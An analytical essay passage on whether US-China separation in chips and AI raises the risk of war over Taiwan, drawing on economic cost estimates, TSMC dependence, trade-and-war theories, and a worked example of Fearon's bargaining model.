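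The model combines three kinds of damage. The first is a chip shortage. Without Taiwan, the world loses 62% of its capacity for the most advanced processors and 31% for simpler ones, and factories in the model cut their output in line with the chip supply. In the war, China also stops exporting its own chips. Production outside China then falls by 75% for advanced electronics and by 65% for cars and other goods that use chips, while Chinese manufacturers lack only 30% of the chips they need. The second is disruption to trade. Commerce between the United States and China stops, American allies and China impose 50% tariffs on each other, and Asian ports lose capacity. The third is a financial shock about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

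Bloomberg Economics doesn't say exactly how much of the loss comes from chips. The blockade scenario is a rough guide, because it stops Taiwan's chip exports without a wider war, and the loss of chips causes most of the damage. China would lose about four fifths as much in the blockade as in the war, and the United States about half as much.

Making its own chips would not necessarily spare China most of the cost, because the model counts only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock for each industry. If an industry would lose 30% of its output for lack of chips and 25% for lack of foreign customers, the model counts a 30% loss. If that industry no longer needed Taiwanese chips, its loss would fall only to 25%, because it would still lack foreign customers.

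USIP's *Costly Conflict* cites an earlier Bloomberg estimate, from January 2024, that put China's loss in a war at 16.7%. The fall to 11% in the 2026 estimate is weak evidence that self-sufficiency is already making war cheaper for Beijing. In the 2026 model, Chinese factories keep their supply of Chinese chips, which could explain part of the fall, but the two estimates may also differ in method.

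*The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (Rhodium Group, December 2022) estimates that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk each year. It doesn't estimate how much GDP would fall. Companies that depend on Taiwanese chips account for $1.6 trillion of the total, on the simple assumption that an industry loses revenue in proportion to the share of its chips that TSMC makes. The total excludes the effects of sanctions and any military response. Magnier, in *Sanctions against China in case of a Taiwan war*, reports a separate estimate that full G7 sanctions could cost the world economy $3 trillion. The two figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

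A war might hurt China's economy even if governments did not agree on sanctions. CSIS's *Scared Strait* argues that "the conflict is the sanction", because investors would flee at the first sign of war and the market reaction would at first do far more damage than financial sanctions.

All these estimates are rough. Bloomberg Economics assumes a year of fighting for simplicity, though it thinks a few months more plausible, and stockpiles could reduce the losses. But it leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, and a crash in AI shares could be worse than its model implies. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in early 2026. Two years earlier, its twenty largest were worth about $7.4 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*.

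### How much rests on TSMC

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from about 60% to over 90%. Rhodium Group's 2022 study used 92% for chips below 10 nanometres. Bloomberg Economics uses 62%, based on capacity in 2024, and an industry count for late 2025 gives about 60% at 7 nanometres and below. Differences in date and definition explain some of the gap. None of these figures is a good guide to AI chips, because nearly every AI chip outside Huawei's supply chain passes through TSMC.

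Chip factories outside Taiwan reduce the exposure, but slowly. Bloomberg Economics estimates that if war came in 2026, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen could together build up to 1.9 million fewer vehicles. The figure falls to about 1 million by 2030, as advanced chip production expands in the United States and Europe. Cars are a relatively easy case, because battery-electric models rely heavily on older chips that other countries can make. AI processors also need advanced packaging, which mounts them beside their memory. If that can only be done in Taiwan, chips made in the United States would be of little use in a war. The war scenario also assumes that losing Taiwanese packaging and materials would disrupt chip plants in other countries.

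Smartphones are an example of how separation affects T. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales in a war, because only Taiwan makes the processors it needs. Huawei would be partly insulated, because American controls forced it to build a separate supply chain.

### From less trade to less deterrence

The argument that separation endangers peace has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trade raises the cost of war.
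2. Leaders are less willing to fight when they expect a higher cost.
3. Separation removes trade.
4. Separation therefore makes leaders more willing to fight.

The first premise depends on what the countries trade. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) points out that trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, where the prizes included oil, gas and farmland. A conqueror can seize these and keep using them, but it can't capture a supply chain that runs through the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Pham and Scholten therefore expect trade in irreplaceable components to deter war much better than trade in general.

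The second premise is stronger for small attacks than for large ones. In a chapter of *If China Attacks Taiwan*, Rhodium Group analysts Logan Wright and Charlie Vest argue that economic costs alone would be unlikely to stop Beijing once it had decided on a major war. They expect costs to matter much more if China only wanted to send a signal, for instance by stopping ships bound for Taiwan for a few weeks. The longer such an operation lasted, the more likely economic damage would be to make Beijing back down.

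A short blockade of Taiwan might succeed before the chip shortage hurt China, which weakens chips as a deterrent. Taiwan reportedly stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which provides almost half its electricity, and Wright and Vest expect factories' stocks of chips to last longer than Taiwan could hold out alone.

For AI, the third premise is the weakest. China could stop using American AI chips and still sell cars, phones and solar panels worldwide. Its exports equal about 20% of GDP, twice the American share, and Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan crisis would risk hundreds of billions in G7 exports* reports that some 100 million Chinese jobs depend on foreign demand. According to Wright and Vest, Beijing wants its industries to need fewer foreign inputs, but weak spending at home makes its growth depend more on foreign customers.

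China would also lose access to goods that chip factories can't replace. About $1.4 trillion of its trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, according to CSIS's *Disruptions to Trade in the Taiwan Strait Would Severely Impact China's Economy*. A later CSIS report, summarised in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026), finds that 58% of China's seaborne imports, including much of its oil and coal, used the strait in 2024. These figures overstate the harm from closing the strait alone, because ships can sail east of Taiwan for slightly more fuel. That route would also be dangerous in a war between the two navies.

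A split confined to AI would therefore remove only a small part of T, while a wider one could remove much more. Rhodium Group, which favours such a wider split, sees China's need for foreign markets as a weakness that the United States and its partners can use. But governments that have already shut out Chinese robots and telecoms equipment can no longer threaten to do so in a crisis over Taiwan.

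### 1914, 1941 and expected trade

The First World War is the standard objection to the argument that trade makes war less likely, since it broke out when the European powers traded with one another more than ever before. The war shows that trade doesn't guarantee peace. Trade may still have reduced the risk, because it could have helped to calm earlier crises, though nobody knows how many.

The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile cases like this with the idea that trade restrains governments. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that the key variable is "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment", as quoted in a roundtable on the book by H-Diplo, a network of historians of diplomacy. A country that depends on imports and expects to keep getting them has a good reason to stay at peace. If it expects to lose them, it may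 prefer to fight while it is still strong.

Japan in 1941 fits Copeland's argument well. It depended on imported oil, the United States cut off its supply that summer, and in December Japan attacked and then seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Law & Liberty's *How should we assess the democratic way of war on Memorial Day?* lists Germany in both world wars among Copeland's other examples. The late Soviet Union is an example of the opposite, because hopes of more trade made its leaders more conciliatory.

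Expectations about trade are hard to measure, though, and historians who know that a war broke out can usually find evidence that some official was worried about trade beforehand. Germany's leaders in 1914 also feared Russia's growing army, and would have feared it whatever their trade prospects. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay on the book, says there is considerable evidence both that interdependence promotes peace and that it makes states feel vulnerable.

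Pham and Scholten tested their claim in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) by comparing international crises to see which combinations of conditions accompanied escalation. They concluded that complex supply chains generally promote peace and that bringing production home could harm it. This is some of the most direct evidence for the argument. But because the study starts from crises, it is better evidence about whether disputes escalate than about whether they begin, and there have been very few crises between countries joined by anything like the chip industry.

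If Copeland is right, the process of separating is more dangerous than the result. While China still needs foreign chips and tools, each new American control gives it a reason to expect worse access later. Once it can make its own, it has little access left to lose. Lithography alone could keep China dependent until 2035 or later, so the risky period could last a decade. The comparison with Japan fails in one important way, because China could not expect to run captured chip factories the way Japan could hope to pump captured oil.

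### A bargaining model with invented numbers

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used a simple model to set out the puzzle of why two rational governments would fight, given that even a war with small losses wastes something.

States A and B both want something worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, so on average A ends up with p − a and B with 1 − p − b. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave A a share between

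p − a and p + b

In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for it with even chances. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both are better off with any peaceful split that gives each at least $31.

Lower costs of war narrow the range of bargains that both states would accept, but some such bargain exists as long as fighting costs anything at all. Cheaper wars are therefore not necessarily likely, because rational states fight only if something stops them from reaching a bargain. Fearon finds two main obstacles. A state may hide its strength or its willingness to fight, or it may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep to a deal.

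To see how hidden information can turn a lower cost into a war, suppose A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight. A asks for p + d. B accepts if d is no more than its own cost of war, b. A doesn't know b, only that it lies between L and H, with every value equally likely. For a demand in that range, the chance of war is

(d − L) / (H − L)

A gains d if B accepts and loses a if B fights, so its expected gain is

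[d(H − d) − a(d − L)] / (H − L)

This is largest when d = (H − a)/2. If this value of d is less than L, A does best to demand L, which B is certain to accept.

Suppose A's cost is 0.2 and B's lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The formula gives (0.3 − 0.2)/2 = 0.05, which is below B's lowest possible cost, so A demands 0.1 more than p and there is no war. Now suppose separation cuts A's cost to 0.05 and B's range to between 0 and 0.2. A's best demand becomes (0.2 − 0.05)/2 = 0.075 more than p. B fights if its cost is below 0.075, which has a probability of 0.075/0.2, or 37.5%. A demands less than before but runs a much greater risk of war, because B's cost may now be close to zero and A loses less if it misjudges that cost.

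Changing one cost at a time shows which matters more:

| A's cost | B's cost | A's demand above p | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.075 | 37.5% |

All these numbers are invented and are not estimates of what war would cost China, Taiwan or the United States. The three-quarters cut in A's cost is far larger than a split in AI could plausibly cause. The example shows only that the mechanism is logically sound.

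It also shows when the mechanism does nothing. A runs no risk of war as long as

H − L ≤ a + L

In words, the uncertainty about B's cost must be no larger than A's own cost plus the lowest cost B could have. If A's cost in the first row falls by a tenth to 0.18 and both ends of B's range fall by 0.02, the uncertainty is still 0.2 and the sum of the two costs is 0.26, so the condition still holds. A modest fall in the cost of war may have no effect until it closes the gap between these two figures.

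Better information can also prevent war when the costs of fighting are low. If A's cost is 0.05 but it knows that B's lies between 0.08 and 0.12, A demands 0.08 and B accepts. B's average cost of war is the same as in the last row of the table. A split that both lowered the cost of war and hid more of each side's position would change both sides of the inequality in ways that make war more likely.

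B can't solve the problem just by saying that it would fight, because it would say so whether or not it meant it. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that a convincing signal has to be one that a less determined state would hesitate to send, such as mobilising an army. Trade may provide another, because a government that cuts off valuable commerce at its own expense shows that it is serious without moving soldiers. After a full separation it would have fewer such signals and might turn to military ones sooner.

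The model measures costs relative to the value of the prize. If Beijing regards unification with Taiwan as almost priceless, even a loss of 11% of GDP could be small by comparison, and removing part of that loss would change little. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker and allows only one offer.

Fearon's other obstacle, the lack of a convincing promise, is more directly linked to AI. A state falling behind may attack early because its rival cannot convincingly promise not to exploit its future strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to the race for superintelligence and describes it as a greater danger than hidden information. On that view, chip controls could raise the risk of war by widening the American lead, even if they left the cost of war unchanged. The danger depends on whether Beijing believes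 such a lead would be decisive, and even American experts disagree about whether it would be.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and abroad call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield", on the theory that China and the United States both need its factories too much to let them be destroyed. Separation weakens the shield by reducing China's need for the factories. American and Taiwanese controls already keep TSMC's best AI chips from many Chinese buyers, and a China that made all its own chips would have even less to lose.

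China would gain little by fighting over the factories, though. TSMC's most advanced lines depend on ASML's lithography machines, specialised Japanese chemicals and design software from several countries. Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the plants and reach the technological frontier at once. As things stand, it couldn't supply the plants it captured. Bombing, power cuts and engineers who refused to work could stop production even sooner. A peaceful takeover might not help either, because Washington could extend its export controls to the island, as Bloomberg Economics notes.

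Chinese self-sufficiency would reduce both what China would lose from a war and what it would gain by winning. If China could make its own lithography machines and chemicals, it might eventually get a captured chip plant running again, but by then it would need one much less.

Beijing might still see an advantage in denying Taiwan's factories to others. In the war scenario, manufacturers outside China suffer much worse chip shortages than those inside. An independent Chinese chip industry would widen that difference, so a war could damage American AI far more than Chinese AI. This is the best argument that separation weakens the shield, because it doesn't require China to operate any captured factories. It applies only while the United States depends on Taiwan for chips.

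Building factories in America removes that incentive but could weaken deterrence. Part of what deters Beijing is the chance that the United States would fight, and Washington would have less reason to do so if it could get its chips elsewhere. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries about the opposite danger, that Taiwan's chips could become a trap for the United States. Both concerns are reasonable, because the dependence that helps protect Taiwan also gives Americans a stake in a war they might otherwise avoid.

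Chips alone are unlikely to determine whether China invades Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics thinks the most likely trigger for an invasion is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to separate permanently. A Chinese leader who believed that would care mainly about preserving the Communist Party's claim to the island, and much less about the condition of TSMC's factories.

### When dependence is the provocation

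Some scholars argue the opposite, that separation could calm relations, because dependence makes governments feel vulnerable and vulnerable governments start wars. *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, by Bonfatti and O'Rourke, models a rising country that relies on imports a stronger rival could blockade. The rising country may attack the rival, or a region rich in the resources it needs, before a blockade can cut off its supplies. This helps explain why Japan, a rising power, attacked in 1941, although many theories expect the declining power to strike first.

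Trade can also create resentment. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Small states are the best bet for keeping world at peace* (2026) cites the "China shock", in which Chinese imports benefited the United States overall but put many factory workers out of work. Their anger fed the nationalism that now shapes American trade policy.

Two recent disputes support this view. China could threaten American industry with mineral bans only because that industry needed Chinese minerals, and the dispute over rented chips arose because Chinese labs needed American chips. Two self-sufficient AI industries would have fewer disputes of this kind. So far, however, the two governments have fought such disputes with licences and tariffs, and none has made a naval battle more likely.

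A split in AI would also leave in place the dependence that matters in Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model. China would still import oil, food and ores by sea, along routes that the American navy could threaten. It would need pipelines, farms and large stockpiles to escape that danger. These preparations would do more than any AI chip to help China endure a long war, and foreign governments would struggle to tell whether Beijing had made them out of fear or to attack.
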